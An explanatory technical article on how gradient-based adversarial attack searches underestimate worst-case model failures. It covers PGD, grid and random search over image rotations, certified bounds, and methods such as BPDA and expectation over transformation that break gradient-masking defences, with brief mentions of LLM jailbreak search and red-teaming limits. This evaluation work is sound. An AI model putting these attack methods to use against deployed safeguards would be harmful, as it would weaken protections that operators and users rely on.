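# When gradient-based attack search underestimates worst-case model failures

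## What a search for failures can and cannot show

Gradient-based attack search tests how badly a machine-learning model can fail. A tester defines which inputs an attacker may use, and a program searches them for one that makes the model err, using the gradient, or slope, of an error score to decide where to look next. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where changing each pixel's brightness by a few levels can turn a correct label into a wrong one. They later applied it to language models, where the failure is usually answering a request that developers trained the model to refuse. The search is meant to find the worst-case failure, which is one that at least one permitted input produces, however rare that input is.

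If the search finds a failing input, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on it again. If it finds nothing, either no failing input exists or the search looked in the wrong places, and the result alone doesn't show which. Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming*, a working document of August 1969, that a program has far too many possible inputs for sampling to establish its correctness, so testing can reveal bugs but never "show their absence". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise reports that red teams, groups that attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, often miss bugs, particularly when their access or resources are limited.

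Random testing is especially poor at finding rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) compares a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the difference. Testers use a directed search because an attacker who searches deliberately does not face those odds.

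A search that finds no failures is still useful evidence when the failure in question is common. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a test of 299 independent prompts has a 95% chance of catching at least one. The same kind of test is nearly useless when the rate is 0.1%, because a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at that rate as at 0.05%. A clean result of any sample size is almost no evidence about whether the model can produce the harmful answer at all.

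### The worst-case problem

Take a test input x with correct answer y, and write f(x) for the model's output. The allowed set S(x) holds every input x′ that the attacker may put in place of x. For images the usual choice is every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some limit ε. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. The worst-case problem is to find

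$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y),$$

the highest loss anywhere in the allowed set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both their attacks and their training method on this problem. They used a limit of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a limit of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The limit has to be small enough that y stays the right answer. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, and no classifier can do anything with that.

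Whether a classifier errs is a yes-or-no quantity with no slope to follow, so the search optimises the loss as a surrogate objective. The most common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above 2.30 means this probability is below 0.1, so some other class must have scored higher and the model errs. Below 0.69, the correct label has more than half the probability, so the model is right. Between these two values, the model may be right or wrong.

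### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Let R, the true failure rate, be the share of test inputs for which S(x) contains at least one failing input. Let R_A be the share for which search A actually returns one. Every success of A is itself a failing input in the allowed set, so every test input that counts towards R_A also counts towards R:

$$R_A \le R, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad 1 - R \le 1 - R_A.$$

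Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which no allowed change causes an error, is 1 − R. Researchers usually publish 1 − R_A under that name, and if this figure is wrong, it is too high. The share of inputs with missed failures is R − R_A, and attack recall is R_A / R. Suppose that failing inputs exist for 600 of 1,000 images, but a search finds them for only 450, and the tester knows only about those. The published robust accuracy is 55%, while the true one is 40%. The search has missed failures on 15% of the images, and its recall is 75%.

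In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define the same kind of gap and call it the model's "obscurity" to an attack. The gap is a bias, so a larger test set does not remove it. Random error in an ordinary test averages out as the tester adds images, but a weak search misses the same sort of failure on every new image.

A search can greatly underestimate how often a model can be made to fail. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities a first network outputs, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced stronger attacks, which succeeded against distilled networks on 100% of images. The paper also describes the alternative of proving a lower bound on robustness, which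 is sound where it works but much harder.

Since every attack gives a valid bound, a tester can run several and count an input as failed if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, did this with a fixed set of four attacks on 49 published models. The combined bound was below the robust accuracy reported in the original paper for 48 of the models, and more than 10 points below for 13.

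All of this assumes that someone checks the successes correctly. This is easy for an image classifier, where the tester only has to compare the labels and confirm that x′ lies in S(x). For a language model, a human or automatic judge has to decide whether the answer was harmful, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge often captures the tester's criterion very imperfectly. False positives can push the measured rate above the true one. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a scoring program that counted refusals as successful jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse) because the refusals quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that pattern-matching scorers flag about 90% of real successes and about 30% of harmless answers. If 5% of attempts succeed, such a scorer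 will report a success rate of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3, or 33%, so the upper-bound argument does not hold when the judge is this inaccurate.

### How a gradient search moves

The slope for a pixel is the change in the loss after a tiny change in that pixel's brightness, divided by the change in brightness. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each part of the input. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, so a program can work backwards through the chain and compute every slope in a single pass, without changing the pixels one at a time. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so one pass gives 784 slopes. These slopes hold only for tiny changes around the current input.

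Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns this into a search:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Return any pixel that has left the allowed set to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, then check whether the model errs.

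In symbols, with sgn for the sign of each slope and Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\right)\right).$$

Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 on CIFAR-10. With the limit of 8, a pixel that began at 100 and has climbed to 107 would go to 109 on the next upward step, and the projection brings it back to 108. (The word "descent" is a leftover from training, where the same procedure lowers the loss. An attack climbs.)

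PGD needs access to the model's weights to compute gradients. Black-box searches, of which there are several kinds, use only the model's outputs.

| Search | How it chooses inputs | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (PGD) | Steps along the slopes of the loss | The model's weights |
| Grid | Tries every point on a regular grid over the allowed set | Outputs |
| Random | Draws points at random and keeps the worst, or makes random changes to the best point so far | Outputs; the second version also needs a score |
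| Evolutionary | Keeps a pool of candidates, alters the best ones and drops the rest | Outputs and a score to rank them by |
| Human | People read the answers and think of something else to try | Outputs |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an attacker who sees the model's output probabilities from one who sees only the final text or label. An evolutionary search doesn't need a score from inside the model, since a second program can grade the text. Random search becomes more like grid search as it tries more points. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that draws k random points and keeps the one on which the model does worst, and as k grows this approaches trying everything. Trying everything is feasible only when the attacker controls a few numbers. Even if each MNIST pixel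 could take just two values, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236.

### Two hills

Suppose that the attacker controls a single number z between 0 and 10, and that the model errs whenever the loss exceeds 1. The loss runs in straight lines between these values:

| z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.20 |

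A broad hill peaks at z = 4, but its peak is too low to be a failure. A narrow hill peaks at z = 9, and the model fails between about z = 8.67 and z = 9.33, which is a fifteenth of the range.

A gradient search that starts at z = 7.2 with steps of 0.5 moves left, because the loss rises in that direction. At z = 4.2 the loss is 0.77. The next step overshoots the peak and lands at 3.7, where the slope has the opposite sign, so the search returns to 4.2. It then alternates between these two points indefinitely and never reaches the nearest failure, which is less than 1.5 to the right of the starting point. A search that starts at 8.2 finds a failure in one step, because the loss there rises to the right and reaches 1.04 at 8.7.

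Any start below 8 ends on the low hill, and any start above 8 finds the failure. A single random start therefore finds it one time in five, and at least one of ten random starts finds it 89% of the time. A grid of the whole numbers from 0 to 10 takes eleven evaluations, uses no slopes, and hits the top of the narrow hill at z = 9. That hit is partly luck, because if the grid were shifted by half a unit, the two points nearest the top would be 8.5 and 9.5, which both have a loss of 0.8, and the grid would miss the failure too. A grid is certain to hit the failure only if its spacing is smaller than the width of the failing stretch.

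### Why gradient attacks became the standard for pixels

Early experiments suggested that the loss around real images does not look like this. If it did, PGD would be a poor test. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but their losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The loss had many local maxima of almost the same height, and it hardly mattered which one the search reached. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a model trained to withstand PGD would also withstand the others.

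They also noted that isolated and much higher maxima might still exist. This caveat matters because all the restarts were PGD runs. A hundred thousand runs would easily find a hill that draws in a fifth of all starts, like the one at z = 9, but would have about a 1% chance of finding one that draws in one start in ten million.

Other evidence favoured PGD at the time. Uesato and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained in the same way with a black-box method that estimates slopes by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points. It left accuracy at 51%, against 47% for a gradient attack, and it succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Carlini and colleagues turned this into a diagnostic rule that gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient attacks, and that when they do better, the gradients are probably misleading. Nasr and colleagues recall that gradient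 programs that needed little compute also broke image defences far more effectively than any human could, which is unusual in computer security.

In later tests, Croce and Hein lowered the robust accuracy of the original CIFAR-10 model from 47.04% to 44.04%. On the original MNIST model, their two improved versions of PGD each stopped at 90.57%, while a random search that uses no gradients reached 88.56%. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a larger gap for an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, whose robust accuracy was more than 22 points higher under PGD with many restarts than under a gradient-free attack. Similar losses from many starts therefore did not guarantee that PGD had found the worst case, even for the small pixel changes it was designed to search.

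A gradient search can miss failures for five reasons. First, it can stop at a local maximum, a point higher than everything near it but lower than the true peak. This happened in the search from z = 7.2, and it happens when the attacker rotates and shifts images instead of altering pixels. Second, the gradient can be uninformative because the loss is flat, noisy or has no defined slope. Third, the input can consist of discrete choices, such as the tokens (words or parts of words) that a language model reads. Discrete choices don't allow tiny steps, so methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) can use slopes only to shortlist replacements. Fourth, the search can have the wrong objective, so that a higher loss brings it no closer to the failure. Fifth, the allowed set S(x) can be too narrow. Even a perfect search of S(x) would miss failures outside it, and those failures count towards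 neither R nor R_A.

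## Local maxima in rotations and translations of images

A gradient search can get stuck on a low hill even when it has only three numbers to choose. Engstrom and colleagues let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it horizontally and vertically by about a tenth of its size. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A person would usually still see the same object. Measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at (u, v) moves to the point (u′, v′), with

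$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v,$$

where θ is the angle and δu and δv are the shifts. Most pixels land between the positions of the new image's pixels, so the program computes each new brightness as a weighted average of its neighbours. This average changes continuously with θ, δu and δv, so the loss has a slope for each of the three numbers and PGD can climb along them.

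Engstrom and colleagues compared three searches. The gradient search starts at a random rotation and shift and takes 200 steps, each 1% of the allowed range (0.6 degrees for the angle). Worst-of-10 is the random search with ten tries. The grid search tries all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles spaced 2 degrees apart. The table gives model accuracy under each search, in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger search. "Augmented" models were trained on images with random rotations and shifts from the same range.

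| Model | Unchanged images | One random change | Gradient | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.53 | 99.35 | 98.78 | 98.33 | 95.79 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02 | 90.92 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.92 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
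| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96 | 68.60 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |

A tester who ran only the gradient search on the standard CIFAR-10 model would report a robust accuracy of 62.69%, but the true figure is at most 2.80%. The grid search lowers accuracy by about 90 points. The gradient search achieves about a third of that drop, and ten random tries achieve about four fifths.

On the augmented ImageNet model, the gradient search appears to have raised accuracy slightly, from 65.96% to 66.05%. This is possible because the search starts from a random transformation and need not return to the unchanged image, and this model is more accurate on randomly transformed images (68.60%) than on unchanged ones. The gradient search lowered accuracy by about two and a half points from its starting points, while the grid search lowered it to 32.90%.

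On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, 200 gradient steps from a random start left about the same accuracy as one random transformation with no gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was slightly higher after the gradient search, so the search was a slightly weaker attack than the random transformation.

The largest gap was on an MNIST model trained to withstand small pixel changes. Its accuracy was 81.23% under the gradient search, 51.18% under worst-of-10 and 1.20% under the grid. Tested with the gradient search alone, this model would have seemed fairly robust to rotation, even though almost every digit had a rotation and shift that made the model misclassify it.

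Rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame, but the models fail even without this loss of information. Engstrom and colleagues padded the images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view and trained new models on the padded images. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet. Many of the failures also need a particular angle together with a particular shift, since the original CIFAR-10 model keeps 24.71% accuracy under a grid search over angles alone and 66.17% under one over shifts alone.

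### Low maxima and separate bands

To see what had stopped the gradient search, Engstrom and colleagues took a few random images from each dataset and plotted the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces have many peaks where the search can get stuck, and most are too low to be failures. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the slope gives the search almost no direction.

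They also took 50 random ImageNet images and marked every tested angle at which the model mislabeled each one. The failing angles form separate bands. A model may label a photograph correctly at 4 degrees, wrongly at 8, correctly at 14 and wrongly again at 22. A search that moves in small steps has to cross the angles between bands, where the model is correct and the loss often falls.

Random tries don't have to cross anything. Let p be the share of the allowed set on which the model fails for a given image. One random try misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

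$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With p = 0.2 and k = 10 this is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. With p = 0.01 it is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Ten tries therefore usually find a failure when an image's failing bands are wide, but usually miss it when they are narrow. Most images fail on only a small share of the grid, but about 10% of the MNIST digits that the model classifies correctly when upright fail on at least a fifth of it.

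The formula also shows that failures are spread unevenly across images. One random change leaves the standard CIFAR-10 model with 60.93% accuracy, so the average p is about 0.39. If every image had this p, ten tries would leave 0.6093^10, or 0.7%, but they leave 20.13%. Some images fail under almost every rotation and translation and account for much of the average, while others fail only in small regions that ten tries usually miss. A tester who puts an average failure rate into the formula will overestimate how many failures random search will find.

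### Whether local maxima explain the gap

The plots cover a handful of images, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it. A simpler explanation, that the search ran out of steps, is unlikely because 200 steps of 1% are enough to cross the whole range twice. A better-behaved loss surface might have let the gradient search succeed. A CIFAR-10 model trained against pixel changes provides some support for this, since its accuracy is 58.33% under one random transformation and 33.24% under the gradient search. The gradients clearly helped there, but the grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.02%.

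Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, found the same weakness in models trained to resist rotations and shifts. One CIFAR-10 model had 88.84% accuracy under the gradient search but 64.26% under the grid search. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 65.01% under the gradient search and 33.40% under the grid search. The gradient search took only five steps, which may explain part of the gap.

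The same weak search still worked well for training. Under one training method, models trained on its examples reached 77.72% accuracy against the grid on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.89% for models trained on worst-of-10 examples. Training uses each image about a hundred times, with a new random start each time, so examples that are somewhat harder than average may be enough. Measuring the worst case, however, requires finding the worst example.

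Restarts would close much of the gap. Ten gradient runs begin at ten random points, so if the search records every point it visits, it does at least as well as worst-of-10. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, that would lower accuracy under attack from 62.69% to about 20% or less. However, testing only the ten starting points would also lower it to about 20%, with no gradient steps.

Each gradient step also takes more compute than a random try, because it needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the slopes. Engstrom and colleagues report that training with ten forward passes and one backward pass takes roughly six times as long as training with one of each, which implies that the two kinds of pass take about the same time. A 200-step run therefore uses as much compute as 400 random tries, or about half the grid. When p = 0.01, 400 random tries succeed 98% of the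 time, which leaves a gradient run almost no room to do better. For rarer failures, with p = 0.001, they succeed 33% of the time. A gradient search would be worth the compute there if it reliably climbed to the failure, but on these surfaces the slopes often don't lead to it.

If local maxima are the problem, a local search without gradients should get stuck too. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, tried an evolution strategy that keeps the best transformation found so far and samples new ones around it. On an MNIST model, with the same ranges of rotation and shift, it left 37.61% accuracy after 10 evaluations and 37.87% after 100. Worst-of-10 left 27.19%, and grid search left 0%. The strategy looks stuck at a poor local maximum, but this is weak evidence. It returns to sampling widely after a few failures in a row, so 100 evaluations should have behaved rather like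 100 random tries and found far more misclassifications than 10 did. A flaw in the implementation could explain the result equally well.

### Where gradients did help

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) report a contrasting result in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects, such as school buses and park benches, and searched over six numbers, three for the object's position and three for its rotation. Finding some failure was easy, since the Inception-v3 classifier labelled the typical object correctly in only 3.09% of random poses. It was harder to find a pose that the classifier would label as one particular wrong class.

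All the searches started from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 iterations. Random search reached the target class in 78% of trials (the median over pairs of object and target). A gradient search that estimated slopes by nudging each parameter up and down reached it in 92%. A third search took its slopes from a differentiable renderer, a program that computes how the picture changes with the pose, and reached the target in only 32%. Alcorn and colleagues found these slopes surprisingly noisy. They warn that the 32% isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because the renderer produced somewhat different images.

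The comparison between 78% and 92% is uneven in two ways. The gradient search described each angle by two numbers, so it had nine parameters, and nudging each of them both ways takes 18 evaluations per step. That makes 1,800 evaluations over 100 steps, while random search used 100. But the choice of targets favours random search, because they were the 50 wrong classes it had hit most often for each object. The experiment does support using random sampling to find a promising region, where gradients can then help to improve the attack. Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search had to start from a single random point, with no such selection.

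### Why three parameters can be harder than thousands of pixels

Gradient search can be harder over the three numbers that describe a rotation and translation than over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), even though grid search is easier with fewer numbers. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of dimensions makes local maxima such an obstacle.

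A point is a local maximum only if the loss falls in every direction from it. If the loss at a point where all slopes are zero is equally likely to curve up or down along each parameter, independently of the others, then one such point in eight is a maximum when there are three parameters. With 3,072 parameters the share is one in 2^3072, so the search can nearly always move in some direction that increases the loss. Real pixels are not independent, so the second figure is not a realistic estimate, but extra parameters do give the search more ways to escape a point where it would otherwise get stuck.

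A pixel attack can also add up many small effects. If raising or lowering each value by one brightness level increases the loss by 0.001, then moving all 3,072 values by the permitted 8 levels adds about 24.6, as long as the slopes stay roughly constant. A cross-entropy of 2.30 is enough for an error, so the search can reach a failure close to the image where it measured the slopes.

A corner of a CIFAR-10 image is about 23 pixels from the centre, so rotating the image by 30 degrees moves that corner by almost 12 pixels. During the rotation, edges and textures move across the positions where the network's filters respond to them, and the loss can rise and fall several times. The slope at the starting angle shows how the loss changes only over the first small part of the rotation.

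### What falls between the points of a grid

The grid is the strongest search in the table, but it can still miss errors. Suppose a model misclassifies an image only at rotations between 10.4 and 11.6 degrees. The grid tests 10 and 12 degrees, where the model is correct, so it counts the image as robust. Running the grid again gives the same result because it tests the same angles.

If a band 1.2 degrees wide could lie anywhere, a grid with 2-degree spacing would hit it 60% of the time (1.2/2). Thirty-one random angles, the same number as in the grid, would hit it 47% of the time, since the band covers 2% of the 60-degree range. The grid does better on average because it never tests angles that are very close together. But more random tries keep improving the odds, while the grid improves only if the tester changes its spacing or moves it.

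The grid can also miss failures between the shifts it tests, and its spacing is much coarser on ImageNet than the number of points suggests. Five shifts between −24 and 24 pixels lie 12 pixels apart, compared with 1.5 on CIFAR-10. A 2-degree turn moves the corner of a 299-pixel ImageNet image by about 7 pixels and the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by less than one. The grid's 31.42% accuracy on ImageNet is probably further from the true worst-case accuracy than its 2.80% on CIFAR-10, which can fall by at most 2.80 points.

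Yang and colleagues tested a finer grid of 7,500 points, with 10 values for each of the two shifts and 75 angles. The angles were about 0.8 degrees apart, close enough that at least one would fall in the band from 10.4 to 11.6 degrees. On nine models trained against rotations and shifts, accuracy was 0.4 to 2.5 points lower than with the coarse grid. The largest drop was on a CIFAR-10 model, from 68.14% to 65.69%, so the coarse grid had found at most 93% of the failures. Yang and colleagues considered this minor and used the coarse grid for the rest of their work. The drop is small compared with the gradient search's shortfall of more than 20 points on similar models. However, the finer grid does not include every point in the coarse one, so counting failures from both would give a slightly lower accuracy than either grid alone.

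Making the grid finer or adding parameters soon requires too much computation. Barbany Mayor also allowed shearing and separate horizontal and vertical scaling. With 31 values for the shear and 5 for each scale, the grid would grow from 775 points to 775 × 775, or about 600,000, per image. The grid wasn't needed in that case, because the larger set of allowed transformations contained so many failures that ten random tries reduced the standard MNIST model's accuracy to 0.16%.

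A search can also place its points where they are most useful. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeoRobust, a black-box program that tests the centre of the allowed set, cuts the set into thirds and tests the new centres. It then keeps cutting the boxes where the model does badly at the centre relative to the box's size, including the largest boxes. Every box is eventually cut, so the search can't stay at a local maximum forever. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with rotation, shifts and scaling combined, GeoRobust reduced accuracy to 46% in about 4.5 seconds per image. A large grid also reduced it to 46%, and random search to 49%.

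GeoRobust's guarantee weakens quickly as parameters are added. With n parameters, the bound on the gap between its result and the true worst case shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/n), where T is the number of rounds. Halving the bound takes about 8 times as many rounds with three parameters and 16 times as many with four. The program also reports a "verified" accuracy, but this is an estimate rather than a proof, because it is based on the steepest slope between tested points and a narrow spike between those points could be steeper.

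### Newer vision models

Vision transformers, like the older networks they replaced, are vulnerable to rotations and shifts. Wang and colleagues ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the accuracy of Swin, a vision transformer, fell from 80.2% to 34.6%. The best model, a large version of BEiT, fell from 85.6% to 65.6%. Larger models tended to hold up better. Training against pixel changes barely helped. An Inception-v3 trained that way classified 30.6% of images correctly under GeoRobust, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary version.

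More recent papers find that image models are still vulnerable to geometric changes, but they don't compare gradient search with grid search. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) measures the worst-case accuracy of several ImageNet transformers under small, realistic shifts, including fractions of a pixel. A transformer designed to respond consistently to such shifts did better than Swin, CvT and an ordinary ViT. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. Mild distortions that resample the image or bend its geometry often reduced accuracy more than noise, compression or colour changes that look much worse to a person. The benchmark applies fixed distortions rather than searching for the worst one, so its figures may well understate the loss of accuracy that a grid search would find.

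### Bounds that cover the gaps

To rule out a failure between two grid points, a tester needs to know how fast the model's margin can change between them. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the model errs when the margin is negative. Suppose the margin is 0.8 at both 10 and 12 degrees and can't change by more than 0.5 per degree. Every angle between them is within 1 degree of a tested one, so the margin stays at 0.3 or above and the model doesn't fail there. If the margin could change by 1 per degree, the guaranteed minimum would be −0.2 and the tester couldn't rule out a failure. Testing at 11 degrees as well, and finding 0.8 again, would rule it out, because every angle would then be within half a degree of a tested one.

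A limit of this kind is called a Lipschitz constant. The smallest valid one for a whole neural network is very hard to compute, so DeepG, a method that Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, applies the idea to the pixels instead. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it works for a short interval of angles:

1. Compute the rotated image at a sample of angles. For each pixel, draw one straight line just below all the sampled brightness values and another just above them.
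2. Calculate a limit on how fast the distance between the pixel's true brightness and each line can change with the angle.
3. Move the lines apart by enough to cover anything the pixel could do between the samples.
4. Calculate the lowest possible score for the correct class, and the highest for every other class, over all images between the lines.

If the correct class wins even in this comparison, no angle in the interval can cause an error. The region between the lines also contains images that no rotation produces, so the method may fail to certify an image that is in fact safe. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound, and the two kinds of test enclose the true value:

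$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under the grid}.$$

Cohen and colleagues replaced DeepG's step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate all at once. On 100 MNIST images with rotations of up to 30 degrees, their version certifies 98%, which is every image that the network classifies correctly without rotation. For these images, no range of failing angles exists, however narrow. The calculation takes 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 for DeepG on their hardware. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the network classifies 74% of the unchanged images correctly and the method certifies 65%. The remaining 9% may have failing angles, or the bounds may just be too loose to certify them.

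Loose bounds can leave many safe images uncertified. When Cohen and colleagues cut the MNIST range into intervals of 6 degrees instead of 1, they certified 86% of images and missed another 12% that were also safe. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel more tightly with several line segments, which raises the 6-degree result to 91% but takes 28 seconds per image. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents a verifier that is fast enough to use during training and does well on networks trained with it. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, however, Cohen and colleagues could get it to certify at most 23% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, while their own method certified 65%.

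Certification also gets harder with larger images. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network without special training for rotations. Engstrom and colleagues searched a range of rotations six times as wide and also included shifts.

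## Defences that make gradients uninformative

In the rotation experiments, the gradients were often accurate but led the search to a low local maximum. A search can also fail because the gradients near the original input are zero, random or misleading, even though failing inputs exist close by. Researchers call this gradient masking. New starting points can help a search avoid a local maximum, but they help much less if the gradients are useless wherever the search starts.

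Ordinary computer arithmetic can cause masking. A classifier gives each class i a score z_i, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities p_i that are proportional to e to the power of each score. For an image with correct class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla z_i.$$

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 0 and all the others have −200. Each wrong class has a probability of about 10^−87. The usual 32-bit number format can't store a positive number below about 10^−45, so the computer records these probabilities as 0 and p_y as 1. The gradient is then zero, so PGD never moves. Dividing all the logits by 10 changes none of the model's decisions, but it raises the wrong classes' probabilities to about 2 × 10^−9, which the computer can store, so the gradient is no longer zero.

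Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unchanged images and 79.67% under an improved PGD that used cross-entropy. Much the same search left only 44.50% when it used the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss they designed to ignore the scale of the logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. Dividing every logit by 10 shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

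### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The table shows one defence for each of the paper's three kinds of masking. It gives accuracy in per cent when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

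| Gradient | Defence | Images | Designers' attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Stochastic | Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| Vanishing | PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

The designers' attacks therefore had a recall of roughly 50%, 67% and 59%.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because some step in the model has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero. Just above 0.70 another digit flips, and the slope is undefined at that jump.

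Athalye and colleagues repaired the attack with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real model forwards to get the true loss. When it works backwards to compute the slopes, it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function of similar shape, such as a ramp in place of a staircase. Some defences only clean up the image, so their output is close to their input. For these, the replacement can be a function that returns its input unchanged, with a slope of 1.

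Suppose a defence rounds every brightness level to the nearest multiple of 10. A pixel at 104 reaches the network as 100, and the true slope for that pixel is zero. If the network's loss rises with brightness at 100, the stand-in passes that slope back to the pixel. The search then raises the pixel to 106, and the network receives 110. Because these slopes are approximate, the search often needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues also used the stand-in on the forward pass, the attack was much weaker or useless, presumably because the search was then increasing the loss of a different model.

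Masking can also undermine adversarial training, in which a model learns from the failures that an attack finds. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%. The repaired attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the attack used in training had been too weak to find the model's real failures.

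Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the model. The second defence in the table resizes each image to a random size and puts it at a random position in a larger frame. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position, and a gradient computed for one of them may not suit the next. The designers attacked a small fixed set of combinations and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead drew new combinations at every step and averaged the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

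$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla L(f(t_i(x)), y),$$

where each t_i is one random transformation. Suppose a pixel's average slope is 1, but single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation is normal, one draw has the right sign 58% of the time, while the average of 100 draws has the right sign 98% of the time. Accuracy fell to zero even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as a failure only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten.

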